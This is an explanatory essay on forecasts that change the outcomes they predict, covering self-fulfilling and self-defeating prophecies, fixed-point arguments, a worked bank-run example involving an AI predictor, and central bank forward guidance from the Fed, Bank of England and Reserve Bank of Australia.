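# How central banks, pollsters, rating agencies and epidemic modellers handle forecasts that change outcomes, and what AI predictors could take from them

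## What happens when a forecast changes the thing it forecasts?

A performative forecast is one whose release or use changes the probability of the outcome it forecasts. Forecasts of human affairs are often performative, unlike an astronomer's forecast of a comet's path. When a central bank publishes the interest rates it expects to set, investors trade on the figures. Voters read polls before they vote, lenders react when a rating agency downgrades a borrower, and people who have seen an alarming epidemic projection may stay at home. An AI predictor is an AI system that people ask for probabilities or forecasts and whose answers they then act on. If enough people act on an answer, it can also change the outcome.

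*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where it refers to utterances such as "I promise", with which a speaker does something instead of describing something. Machine-learning researchers have used the word since 2020 for predictive models that change the data they predict. By the mid-1950s, sociologists and economists had already worked out a good part of the logic of forecasts that change outcomes.

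### Bank runs and traffic jams

The best-known example is a bank run that the sociologist Robert Merton described in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In 1932, the Last National Bank is sound, but a false rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Two dozen factory workers queue to withdraw their money. Anyone who believes the rumour has a reason to withdraw before the others do, and more people join when they see the queue. Because the bank has lent out much of what its customers deposited, it cannot pay everyone at once, and the withdrawals make it insolvent.

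Merton's bank was invented. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology*, calls the story a parable and notes that Merton mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination. He had something closer to evidence there. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers broke strikes. Exclusion left those workers with few other jobs, so some did break strikes, and the unionists took this as confirmation. In industries where unions later admitted Black workers, the strikebreaking virtually disappeared, which suggests that exclusion had caused it rather than resulted from it.

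From here on, a self-fulfilling forecast means a performative forecast that makes its own outcome more likely. This is broader than Merton's definition, which requires a belief that starts out false and then comes true. A forecast that raises the risk of a bank run from 20% to 25% counts as self-fulfilling even if no run follows. Merton's warning about track records still applies. Someone who starts a false rumour that closes a bank can cite the closure as proof that they were right all along, and Merton called the result a "reign of error".

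Merton described the opposite case in a footnote and called it "suicidal prophecy". A self-defeating forecast makes its own outcome less likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of drivers leaving a concert. An accident has partly blocked the main road, and a navigation service predicts that a small country road will be faster. So many drivers follow the advice that the country road fills up and is no longer faster.

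Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains the difference between the two cases by how people respond when they expect others to act. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers looking for an empty road. Most real audiences probably contain some of each, so forecasters can't infer the direction of the effect from the subject of the forecast alone and have to investigate it.

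### Can a published forecast be right?

Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later helped to found game theory, thought that public economic forecasts were bound to fail. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) retells the argument of his 1928 thesis, which was that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach will cause economic activity that alters the predicted outcome.

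If the forecaster allows for the reaction in advance, people will react to the corrected forecast, which will then need another correction. Morgenstern illustrated this regress with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. Holmes plans to take the train to Dover, and Moriarty plans to catch him there. Holmes foresees this and decides to get off at an earlier station, but Moriarty foresees that too, and so on without end.

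Endless corrections can still converge on a number, and two works from 1954 explored this possibility. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers respond to a published price forecast. Herbert Simon studied elections in which voters respond to a published poll. All three researchers asked whether some forecast would still be correct after people had reacted to it.

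Let p be the published probability of an event. The response function f gives the event's true probability, f(p), once p is published. If publishing a 30% chance of a bank run leads to withdrawals that make the true chance 40%, then f(0.3) = 0.4. For an eclipse, f is flat because publishing a forecast doesn't change the probability. Higher forecasts make the event more likely where f slopes upwards, as in the bank run, and less likely where it slopes downwards. A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that f(p) = p.

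Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that if f is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, then it has at least one fixed point. This can be seen on a graph of f, with the published forecast along the bottom and the true probability up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The forecast equals the true probability at every point on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so f has a fixed point wherever its curve touches that diagonal. When the forecast is 0, the true probability cannot be below 0, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. When the forecast is 1, the true probability cannot exceed 1, so the curve ends on or below it. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, a continuous curve cannot join those two ends without touching the diagonal.

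The difference f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals 0 for some p from 0 to 1. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which was used in the 1954 work.

This proof refutes the claim that publishing a forecast must always make it wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani went further than the proof does when they concluded that the main difficulty in social prediction is getting the private forecast right, the one nobody else sees. The proof shows that a correct public forecast exists somewhere on a curve, but that is of little use to a forecaster who cannot find it. The proof also depends on the curve having no jumps.

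### Jumps

People often act on thresholds, and when they do, there may be no correct forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a fixed cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is a 70% chance of graduating, and a student has an 80% chance with the extra help and a 60% chance without it. Any forecast below 70% is too low, because the student then gets help, and any forecast of 70% or more is too high, because the student doesn't.

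A jump in the curve can leave a forecaster with no correct forecast to publish only if it goes downwards, as it can when forecasts are self-defeating. The curve has to get from above the diagonal to below it, and only a downward jump can take it across without touching. The student's curve drops from 80% to 60% as the forecast passes the cut-off, so it misses the diagonal. In a pure bank run, where more alarm always means more withdrawals, any jump goes upwards, so a correct forecast exists even if every depositor panics at exactly the same figure.

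The cosmologist John Barrow made a broader objection in a letter to *The Times Higher Education Supplement*. He argued that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things such as choices, and voters choose one candidate or another with nothing in between. This is mathematically correct, but it matters less in practice than it seems to. If thousands of people switch their choices at slightly different forecast values, the outcome changes in very small steps as the forecast changes, and some forecast will be wrong by no more than about the size of one step. The error can be large when many people switch at the same value, as happens under a rule with a cut-off.

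Perdomo suggests randomising forecasts to get around jumps in f. In the school example, the forecaster could publish a figure just under 70% for a random half of such students and 70% for the other half. Across both halves, 70% would graduate, so the forecasts would be right on average. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can learn to make such forecasts without knowing f in advance, however badly f jumps. The average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials.

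The drawback in the example is that a coin toss decides which students get help. The method also needs many trials of the same situation, which a school district or a hospital may have but the forecaster of a single election does not. Forecasts that are right on average may also be uninformative. In Perdomo's test case, the true probability is always one percentage point nearer to 50% than the published figure, or one point past 50% when the forecaster publishes exactly 50%. Randomising around 50% is accurate on average, but each outcome remains as unpredictable as a coin toss. Always forecasting 0% would be wrong by one point, but the outcome would then be almost certain.

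### What the forecaster has to know

Even when f is smooth, a forecaster who wants to publish a fixed point has to know f, which depends partly on how much people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera stresses that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, the correct forecast is different for each degree of belief.

In an invented example, an event has a 20% chance if nobody heeds the forecast, and full belief adds 0.6 times the published figure, so f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. The correct forecast is then 50%. If only half the audience believes the forecast, the function becomes 0.2 + 0.3p, and the correct forecast is about 29%. If the forecaster wrongly assumes full belief and publishes 50%, the true probability becomes 35%, so that one mistake causes a 15-point error.

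Later work has mostly made the 1954 result look more fragile. In 1964 K. W. Rothschild extended the model to farm prices that adjust over time and, according to Palacio-Vera, found that the price never reached equilibrium unless the public forecast was perfect. In *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), Jordan modelled a whole economy under uncertainty. Jordan showed that unless forecasters draw on a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

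Palacio-Vera's own model gives some forecasters better prospects. People in the model revise their expectations after each error. If a good share of them are hermits, the outcome settles at a level that does not depend on the forecast, much as traffic spreads over two roads until neither is faster. A forecaster who can work out that level privately can also publish it accurately, without knowing how many people will believe it. If nearly everyone is a tracker, there is no such level. The outcome follows people's expectations, so the forecaster is limited by credibility rather than knowledge, and one whom everybody believes can publish a correct forecast even if no correct private forecast was possible.

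### A bank run with three correct forecasts

An audience of trackers raises a further difficulty, because f may cross the diagonal more than once. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example that can be worked through by hand. A newspaper has an AI predictor that estimates the probability of a run on a certain bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the figure. The response function is

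f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The second term is the gap between the published forecast and the true probability of a run. It is zero when any of the three brackets is zero, which happens at p = 0.1, p = 0.6 and p = 0.9. So for the same bank, the true probability of a run is 10% if the newspaper publishes 10%, 60% if it publishes 60%, and 90% if it publishes 90%.

Any other forecast is wrong: too high between 10% and 60%, and too low between 60% and 90%. If the published forecast is 30%, the brackets are 0.2, −0.3 and −0.6. Their product is 0.036, and 1.5 times that is 0.054, so the true probability is 0.3 − 0.054, or 24.6%. For a published forecast of 70%, the same calculation gives 71.8%.

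Now suppose that the newspaper corrects itself. Each day it publishes the probability that the previous day's forecast brought about, and readers respond afresh.

| Corrections made | Starting from 55% | Starting from 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 65% |
| 1 | 54% | 66% |
| 5 | 45% | 72% |
| 10 | 22% | 83% |
| 15 | 10% | 89% |

Two forecasts that start ten points apart end up almost eighty points apart, even though the newspaper makes an honest correction every day. This happens because each correction close to a fixed point multiplies the remaining error by roughly the slope of f there. The slope is −0.035 + 4.8p − 4.5p², which comes to 0.4 at the 10% forecast, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. An error of one point near 10% shrinks to 0.4 of a point and then to 0.16, while the same error near 60% grows to about 1.2 points and then to 1.5. The 60% forecast is therefore correct but unstable,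 and a newspaper could stay there only by hitting it exactly. Every lower starting point leads to 10% and every higher one to 90%.

If the slope of f stays between −1 and 1 everywhere, with some margin, then by Banach's fixed-point theorem there is exactly one fixed point, and repeated correction always converges to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar condition for machine-learning models that engineers retrain on data the models' own predictions have influenced. Retraining settles down if the population reacts weakly enough to the predictions. When the slope is negative, each correction overshoots to the other side, as when drivers swing between two roads, and the overshoots shrink only if the slope is between −1 and 0.

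The calculation assumes that readers respond to every new figure as if it were the first. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the basic theory of performative prediction also leaves out memory of earlier forecasts. But depositors remember, and money they withdrew on Monday may not return when the forecast falls on Tuesday. In a real bank run, the early forecasts would matter more than they do here, and a newspaper might never get the chance to revise a high forecast down.

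Suppose there are a hundred such banks. A predictor that publishes 10% for each can expect about ten runs, and one that publishes 90% can expect about ninety. Both have excellent records, and standard accuracy scores rate them equally because 10% and 90% leave the same amount of uncertainty. The second predictor would see no sign in its data that anything was wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken such resting points to echo chambers, because a forecaster's observations there never contradict the forecast. The situation resembles Merton's reign of error, except that nobody has published anything false.

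The newspaper therefore cannot use accuracy to choose among the three forecasts. Most people would choose 10% because bank runs are bad, which is a judgement about outcomes. It is also hard to know how far such judgements should influence a forecast. Publishing 0% would lower the true risk to about 8%, roughly as low as this function goes, but the forecast would be false. Readers who found out would presumably believe the next one less, which would change f itself.

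The effect of a published forecast depends on who reacts to it. A curve of the outcome against the published forecast will look very different for a few professional traders, a whole electorate and a set of contracts with the same cut-off. Some curves will be shallow, some steep and some will have jumps. The direction of the reaction matters just as much, because a self-defeating forecast may have no correct value to publish, while a self-fulfilling one may have several. If there are several, it also matters whether the choice between them belongs to the forecaster, to someone with authority over the forecaster, or to nobody who will admit to making it.

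## How do central banks publish forecasts that markets act on?

The newspaper with three correct forecasts could not decide whether depositors withdrew their money. A central bank has more control, because it sets the short-term interest rate whose future path it forecasts. Governments or legislatures also give most central banks a goal, often inflation of about 2% a year, so a bank that could steer the economy to several outcomes has a mandate to choose among them.

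Central banks also often want people to react to their forecasts. One example is forward guidance, a central bank's statements about the likely future path of its own interest rate. Forward guidance has usually failed if it doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

A central bank only partly controls what it forecasts. It sets the rate on very short loans, but inflation and unemployment depend on what millions of households and firms do. Its forecast of its own rate is therefore partly a plan, and its inflation forecast is a prediction of how everyone else will behave given that plan.

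### From a few words to the cost of a loan

Few households or firms borrow overnight, so guidance has to work through longer-term interest rates. The yield on a two-year government bond is roughly the average short-term rate investors expect over the two years, plus a premium for risk. Suppose investors expect a rate of 3% in both years, and the central bank then persuades them that it will be 4% in the second. Leaving the premium aside, the yield rises from 3% to about 3.5% at once, before the bank has changed its rate. Lenders use such yields to price fixed-rate mortgages and company loans. More expensive loans reduce spending, which slows inflation, usually a year or more later.

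The market's reaction can also change the rates the bank needs to set. If a forecast of rate rises pushes up yields and this cools the economy, the bank needs fewer rises than it forecast, so the forecast can be partly self-defeating even when everyone believes it. The bank can allow for this in the path it publishes, but only if it knows how strongly its forecast affects yields and how strongly yields affect the economy.

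The evidence is best for the first link. On 28 January 2004 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, left its interest rate unchanged, as investors had fully expected. But its statement replaced a phrase about keeping policy loose for a "considerable period" with one saying it could be "patient" about tightening. Within half an hour, the yield on two-year US government bonds rose by 0.20 percentage points and the five-year yield by 0.25. The Fed did not raise its rate until the end of June.

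Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson (2005), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, investigated whether that day was typical. They collected price changes in 30-minute windows around 138 Fed announcements from 1990 to 2004. Other news rarely arrives in so short a window, so the announcement probably caused most of the movement. They then separated surprises about the current rate from a "path factor", which measures changes in investors' rate expectations for the coming year that didn't affect the current rate. Nine of the ten largest path factor values fell on days when the Fed issued a statement.

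Gürkaynak and colleagues scaled the two kinds of surprise so that each moved interest-rate expectations for a year ahead by the same amount. On that scale, a one-point surprise about the current rate raised ten-year yields by 13 basis points, and a one-point path surprise raised them by 28. Path surprises accounted for 75% to 90% of the explainable movement in five- and ten-year yields. Investors presumably reacted to the statements because they expected the Fed to act on them later, so Gürkaynak and colleagues do not conclude that words can replace actions.

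The next links are harder to measure. In *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (2012), Campbell, Evans and colleagues found that path surprises also raise corporate bond yields, which matter more directly for investment. In *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (2013, revised 2018), Nakamura and Steinsson used inflation-protected bonds to estimate real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. In their data for 2000 to 2014, a surprise that raised the one-year yield by 100 basis points raised the two-year real yield by 106. Expected inflation barely moved for the first three years and fell by about 20 basis points at horizons of five and ten years.

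They could not follow the effect as far as output, because the surprises were small, with a standard deviation of about 5 basis points, and too many other things affect output over the following quarters. Window studies can therefore show that guidance moves yields, but economists have to rely on models and other evidence for much of what happens afterwards.

### Forecasts and promises

In January 2012 the Fed announced that it expected to keep its interest rate exceptionally low until at least "late 2014". The rate was already close to zero, so the Fed had almost no room to cut it. Several economists had argued that a central bank in this position can still raise spending by promising to keep the rate at zero for longer than the economy will need. If people believe the promise, they expect a boom later and have a reason to spend more now.

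"Late 2014" could have been such a promise. It could also have been a forecast that the economy would be weak until then, so the Fed would keep its rate low under its normal policy. Campbell and colleagues named the two kinds of guidance. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, is a forecast of the economy and the bank's likely actions, without a commitment. Odyssean guidance is a public commitment, named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he would stay on his ship.

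A forecast of low rates and a promise of low rates can have opposite effects. If people hear that rates will stay low because the economy will be weak, they may cut their spending and make the weakness more likely. If they hear a promise to keep rates low even after the economy recovers, they may spend more and make the weakness less likely. The same statement can therefore help a forecast of weakness come true or help prevent it from doing so, depending on whether people read the statement as a forecast or a promise.

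Listeners can reasonably confuse a forecast with a promise, because both can name the same path for interest rates. They differ only in what the bank would do if the economy recovered early, which nobody can observe until that happens. The 2012 paper uses only public information to study the question, even though Charles Evans, one of its four authors, regularly attended meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the Fed's rate.

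An explicit promise would not remove all doubt. By the time the bank has to keep it, the promise has already affected spending. If inflation is rising, both the bank and the public will then prefer a higher rate than the one it promised, and only concern for its reputation would stop the bank from breaking its word. Investors who foresee this temptation may ignore the promise from the start.

Past behaviour doesn't settle the question either. Campbell and colleagues compared the interest rates that markets expected a year ahead with those implied by a simple rule based on inflation and economic activity. From 1996 to 2007, the gap had a standard deviation of only 9 basis points. The public had evidently learned how the Fed usually behaved, but they note that a bank with reliable habits would produce the same pattern as one that had committed itself.

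### Whose interest-rate path?

Any inflation forecast needs an assumption about interest rates. A central bank can state that assumption and publish a conditional projection, which describes what would happen if its stated assumptions held, without claiming that they will. The simplest assumption is that the rate will stay where it is. This commits the bank to nothing, but often nobody expects the rate to stay constant, which makes the forecast hard to use.

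Since 2004 the Bank of England has based its main forecasts on the interest-rate path that market prices imply, instead of announcing its own. The forecasts are less neutral than this makes them look, because traders can compare them with the Bank's 2% inflation target.

Suppose inflation in two years will be 2% if the interest rate averages 4% until then, and 0.4 percentage points higher for every percentage point the rate averages below that. Traders expect the rate to average 3%. The bank puts their 3% into its model and publishes an inflation forecast of 2.4%. Traders know that the bank does not want inflation above 2%, so they infer that the rate they expect is too low. If they also know how much inflation responds to the rate, they can work out that the rate has to average 4%. Once they expect 4%, yields rise and inflation comes out at 2% instead of the published 2.4%, because traders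 understood what the forecast implied about the interest rate.

Traders can tell from the forecast which way to move their expected rate, but not how far. Those who believe that each percentage point on the rate lowers inflation by 0.8 points will raise their expectation only to 3.5%. The bank's next inflation forecast will be 2.2%, they will move to 3.75%, and each further round will halve the remaining gap. Traders who believe that the effect is only 0.1 points will jump to 7%, and if they never revise that belief, each later correction will overshoot by more than the last. As with the newspaper's daily corrections, whether the forecasts and expectations settle down depends on how strongly the audience reacts.

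The Bank of England sent a message of this kind in November 2022. Traders expected its rate to peak at about 5.25% the following year. On that assumption, the Bank's central forecast put inflation below target after two years and close to zero after three, which implied that the expected path was too high. The Bank also said outright that it expected a lower peak than markets were pricing in. Inflation then proved more persistent than the Bank had forecast, and in August 2023 it raised its rate to the 5.25% that traders had expected. The Bank had not broken a promise, because a conditional projection isn't one, but its message may still have hurt households that put off fixing their mortgage rates because of it.

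A central bank can avoid the inference problem by publishing the interest rate path it expects to follow. New Zealand's central bank has done this since 1997, Norway's since 2005 and Sweden's since 2007. The staff work out the rate path together with the inflation and output forecasts, so that the path and the forecast economy respond to each other. In the terms of the previous section, they look for a fixed point and publish it. A forecaster that doesn't set an interest rate could not do this as directly.

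The fixed point holds only if investors more or less believe the path. If traders expect lower rates than the bank has published, yields will be lower than the bank assumed, spending will be stronger, and the inflation forecast will be too low. The bank must then follow its path despite the disbelief or revise it. Sweden's Riksbank had this trouble in the early 2010s, when it repeatedly published rising paths while its actual rate fell, eventually below zero. A bank has a great deal of influence over its forecast because it sets the rate, but it has to respond to an economy it doesn't control.

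Publishing a single path also requires a committee to agree on one. The Fed's committee has up to nineteen participants, and since 2012 the Fed has published their rate projections anonymously in a "dot plot". Each dot shows where one participant thinks the rate should be at the end of a given year. Participants also forecast growth, unemployment and inflation, each assuming that the Fed will follow the policy he or she considers appropriate. The plot therefore combines up to nineteen projections based on different assumptions. Investors usually look at the median dot, but the committee never votes on it, and the participant with the median rate projection may not have the median inflation forecast.

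The projections still move markets. The Fed publishes them at every other scheduled meeting, and Martinez and Sinclair (2025), in *When the Fed Reveals Its Hand*, found that interest-rate surprises are typically 1.5 to 2 times as large at those meetings as at meetings without projections. They then compared the published medians with what market participants in a Bloomberg survey expected the Fed to project. The gap explained up to about 30% of the variation in interest-rate surprises at projection meetings, and essentially all of the difference in the size of surprises between the two kinds of meeting.

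Martinez and Sinclair argue that larger surprises are a sign of successful communication, because a projection that contained nothing new would not move prices. This is plausible, but the Fed's publication schedule probably matters too. In their model, investors treat the last published projections as current until the next set appears, so changes in the committee's views can build up for months and then reach the market in one afternoon. Publishing projections more often might give investors the same total information with smaller price jumps. The Federal Reserve (2026) released another set after its September 2026 meeting, though it otherwise pulled back from guidance that year.

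### Thresholds and fan charts

A central bank can publish conditions for its rate decisions instead of a path. People then learn something about its reaction function, which is how it sets its rate in response to economic data (not to be confused with the response function f). In 2011 Evans proposed that the Fed keep its rate at zero until unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. In December 2012 the Fed replaced its calendar date with a similar rule. It would keep the rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, its inflation forecast for one to two years ahead stayed at or below 2.5%, and longer-term inflation expectations remained stable. The Bank of England adopted a 7% unemployment threshold in August 2013, with its own safeguards.

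Thresholds reduce some of the problems that the "late 2014" guidance caused. When good economic news arrives, investors can expect the first rate rise sooner without a new statement from the bank. The bank also has less need to name a distant date that people might take as a forecast of prolonged weakness. The inflation condition limits the promise but makes it easier to believe, because the promise no longer applies in the situation where the bank would most want to break it.

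Investors still have to forecast when the economy will cross the threshold, and the bank's own forecast can mislead them. The Bank of England expected unemployment to stay above 7% until 2016, but official figures showed it below 7% within about eight months. Neither bank had promised to raise its rate when unemployment reached the threshold. US unemployment fell below 6.5% in spring 2014, just after the Fed had dropped the numbers from its statement, and the Fed did not raise its rate until December 2015.

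Investors may also treat a central forecast as more certain than it is, a problem that fan charts address. The Bank of England began publishing them for inflation in 1996. It draws shaded bands that spread out from the latest data, so that inflation should fall within the fan about nine times in ten. Wide bands may discourage people from reacting too strongly to the central forecast.

A fan does not remove the feedback. If the Bank draws it around a forecast based on the market's rate path, the bands show how uncertain inflation would be if the rate followed that path, not how likely the Bank is to choose a different one. In the invented example above, a fan centred on 2.4% would accurately show the uncertainty around an outcome that the bank intends to prevent. Norway's central bank has also drawn fans around its own rate path, which at least makes it clear that the path is not a promise.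 In a 2024 review for the Bank of England, former Fed chair Ben Bernanke recommended that it drop fan charts.

### Do investors learn about the economy or about the Fed?

Nakamura and Steinsson found that professional forecasters raise their growth forecasts after an unexpected signal of higher rates. If the signal were only a tightening of policy, forecasters should lower them instead. The data came from the Blue Chip survey, a monthly poll of about fifty forecasting teams. From 1995 to 2014, a surprise that raised the one-year yield by one percentage point went with an increase of about one point in forecast growth over the next year. A surprise of typical size went with an increase of about a twentieth of a point. Campbell and colleagues had earlier found that forecasters lower their unemployment forecasts after such surprises.

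Both papers attribute this to an information effect. When the Fed signals higher rates, forecasters suspect that it has seen strength in the economy that they missed, so they become more optimistic. The Fed has little secret data, but it employs many economists to interpret the public data, and private forecasters might reasonably give weight to their conclusions. Nakamura and Steinsson estimated that about two-thirds of the reaction of real interest rates reflects changed beliefs about what rate the economy needs, and one-third reflects tighter policy relative to that rate.

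If Nakamura and Steinsson are right, guidance is risky when the interest rate is at zero, because a bank that reveals a gloomy outlook lowers spending and cannot cut its rate to compensate. They note that withholding bad news may then be the best policy, which is uncomfortable for a bank whose influence depends on people believing what it publishes. They also warn against exaggerating the Fed's power over output, since much of what it reveals would have come out later anyway.

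Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, argue that the correlation has a simpler cause. The Blue Chip survey is monthly, so a revision also reflects economic news published that month before the Fed's meeting. Suppose a strong jobs report leads forecasters to raise their growth forecasts. The Fed reacts to the same report by tightening more than investors expected, because they underestimated how strongly it responds to news. Growth forecasts and interest-rate surprises then rise together even if forecasters learn nothing about the economy from the Fed.

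The eight meetings that contribute most to the correlation fit this account. Four took place when the economy was clearly weakening, as in January 2008, and four when it was strengthening, as in January 2004, when the Fed replaced "considerable period" with "patient". When Bauer and Swanson controlled for economic and financial news in data from 1990 to 2019, the correlation changed sign. A one-point tightening surprise was then associated with a cut of about 0.6 points in forecast growth, though the size is quite uncertain (standard error 0.26).

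In July 2019 the researchers also surveyed the chief economists of all 52 firms in the Blue Chip panel, and 36 replied. Asked how they would respond to a dot plot that pointed to unexpectedly high rates, 18 said they would lower their growth forecasts, 14 would leave them unchanged, 4 said it depended on other factors, and none would simply raise them. Of the 34 who answered a question about the Fed's own economic forecasts, 24 said they did not revise theirs in response. The researchers acknowledge that forecasters may not like to admit copying the Fed, but the answers are still hard to reconcile with a large information effect among these forecasters.

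Research since then has found new support for the information effect but hasn't settled the dispute. Jarociński and Karadi (2025), in *Disentangling Monetary Policy, Central Bank Information, and Fed Response to News Shocks*, split the surprises into pure policy shocks, differences between the Fed's and the market's view of the economy, and investors' mistakes about the Fed's reaction function. They found a robust information component, while mistakes about the reaction function mattered in daily data but had little impact in monthly data. Ricco and Savini (2025), in *Decomposing Monetary Policy Surprises*, also attribute the puzzling responses to information.

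Bauer and Swanson showed that earlier economic news predicts the market's surprises at Fed meetings, and took this as evidence that investors misjudge the Fed's reaction function. *Interest Rate Surprises When the Fed Doesn't Speak* (Miranda-Agrippino and Williams, 2026) challenges this account most directly. It measured interest-rate movements on days when the Fed was silent, in the half hour around the publication of inflation and employment figures. Earlier news predicted those movements in much the same way, although the figures contain no direct information about how the Fed behaves. The paper found no systematic predictability at randomly chosen times on the same days.

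This weakens one argument for the reaction-function account but does not affect the survey evidence. Investors may also use new inflation figures to reconsider the Fed's past decisions, though Miranda-Agrippino and Williams expect that effect to be small. On present evidence, some investors probably do learn about the economy from the Fed, but the original estimate of two-thirds looks too uncertain for a central bank to rely on when choosing its words. The size of this information effect matters because it helps determine whether publishing a lower rate path encourages or discourages spending.

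### The forward guidance puzzle

Central banks use economic models to estimate what a promise about future rates will do, and the standard ones give implausibly large answers. The reason is visible in the equation for spending in the textbook New Keynesian model. Let x₀ be output this quarter and r₀ the real interest rate, both measured as differences from their normal levels. The equation is

x₀ = x₁ − σr₀,

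where x₁ is the output that people expect next quarter and σ is a positive number that measures how strongly spending responds to the interest rate. Next quarter's output depends in the same way on the quarter after it, so repeated substitution gives

x₀ = −σ(r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …).

Every future real rate affects today's output as much as today's rate does. Suppose the bank promises to lower the real rate by one point for a single quarter five years from now, and to leave it unchanged in every other quarter. Output rises today by as much as if the bank had cut the rate today for one quarter, and it stays higher for the whole five years, whereas the cut today raises it for only one quarter.

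The effect on inflation is stranger. Firms in the model set prices with future demand in mind, so inflation today depends on output in every coming quarter, with slightly less weight on later ones. If each quarter counts for 99% as much as the one before, a standard assumption, the distant promise raises output in 21 quarters and has a combined effect of

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99²⁰ ≈ 19.

The promise therefore raises inflation today about nineteen times as much as an immediate cut of the same size. If the bank instead promises a fixed path for the nominal interest rate, which isn't adjusted for inflation, the effect is even larger because higher expected inflation lowers the real rate in the meantime.

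Hardly anyone believes real households and firms behave like this. One remedy is to make people in the model respond less to the distant future, for instance because they cannot borrow against future income, plan only a few years ahead or doubt that others will believe the promise. Suppose expected output next quarter has a weight of 0.95 instead of 1 in the spending equation. The promised cut then raises output today by only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of what an immediate cut would. But inflation still rises almost twelve times as much as it would after an immediate cut, because firms continue to look ahead to all the quarters of higher output, so the equation for prices needs a similar change.

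The puzzle affects some of the research above. Nakamura and Steinsson note that standard New Keynesian models, including their own, are very sensitive to interest rates in the far future. Campbell and colleagues used a larger model from the same family to assess "late 2014" as a promise, and concluded that a credible threshold rule could limit the risk of inflation. A model that overstates the effect of promises is likely to overstate both the stimulus and the inflation risk, though the threshold may well have been a good idea.

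Experience cannot easily show how large the overstatement is. The Fed kept its rate near zero for seven years from December 2008 and extended its guidance several times, without causing the boom that these models predict when people believe such a promise. Perhaps the models exaggerate how much people respond to distant interest rates, or perhaps people took the guidance as a forecast of a weak economy, in which case the episode did not test the effect of a believed promise. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) attributes the puzzling reactions of private forecasters entirely to Delphic guidance. But it could not explain a large share of the movement in interest-rate futures on announcement days, and it leaves open the possibility that some investors did hear a promise.

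## Why have some central banks pulled back from guidance?

When the pandemic began in 2020, many central banks cut their interest rates almost to zero and used guidance to bring down longer-term rates. In 2021 and 2022, inflation rose much faster than they had forecast, and the guidance that had helped in the slump became awkward to withdraw. The Reserve Bank of Australia, the Bank of England and the Fed have since changed what they publish.

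Two problems with influential forecasts help to explain these changes. People make plans around such a forecast, which makes it hard for the forecaster to revise. They may also rely on it so heavily that they neglect their own knowledge.

### "2024 at the earliest"

In March 2020 the Reserve Bank of Australia cut its overnight rate to 0.25%. It said it would not raise the rate until there was progress towards full employment and it was confident that inflation would stay within its 2% to 3% target range. It also announced a target of about 0.25% for the yield on three-year government bonds. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so a central bank can hold a yield down by buying the bond whenever the yield climbs above the target. In November 2020 the Bank lowered both the overnight rate and the yield target to 0.10%.

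The Reserve Bank of Australia's commitment depended on economic conditions, but the Bank also said when it expected them to be met. It first said in "at least three years" and then, from February 2021, "2024 at the earliest". In Campbell and colleagues' terms, the date was a Delphic forecast, but much of the public heard an Odyssean promise. The Bank accepted in its *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* (2022) that the date had come to dominate the message and that the conditions were not well understood.

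The yield target made the date harder to change, because the Bank could not revise its forecast much without giving up the target. By 2021 the target applied to a bond that matured in April 2024, and a yield of 0.10% made sense only if the overnight rate was going to stay about that low until then. If the Bank had said it now expected to raise its rate in 2023, investors would have rushed to sell it the bond at a price that was too high by its own forecast.

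Traders did not challenge the Reserve Bank of Australia's yield target until October 2021. For most of September the bond's yield was about 0.01%, well below the target. Yields then rose around the world, and on 22 October the Bank bought A$1 billion of bonds to defend the target. Five days later, unexpectedly high inflation figures pushed the yield from 0.16% to 0.21%. The Bank bought no more in the days before its next board meeting, the yield rose as high as 0.78%, and on 2 November the board abandoned the target. The Bank's *Review of the Yield Target* (2022) describes the exit as disorderly.

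The Reserve Bank of Australia raised its overnight rate in May 2022, at least twenty months earlier than its guidance had suggested, and by mid-2023 the rate was above 4%. Even at the peak of fixed-rate borrowing, more than half of new housing loans had variable rates, so many recent borrowers soon faced higher payments. Governor Philip Lowe apologised to people who had relied on the guidance when they borrowed.

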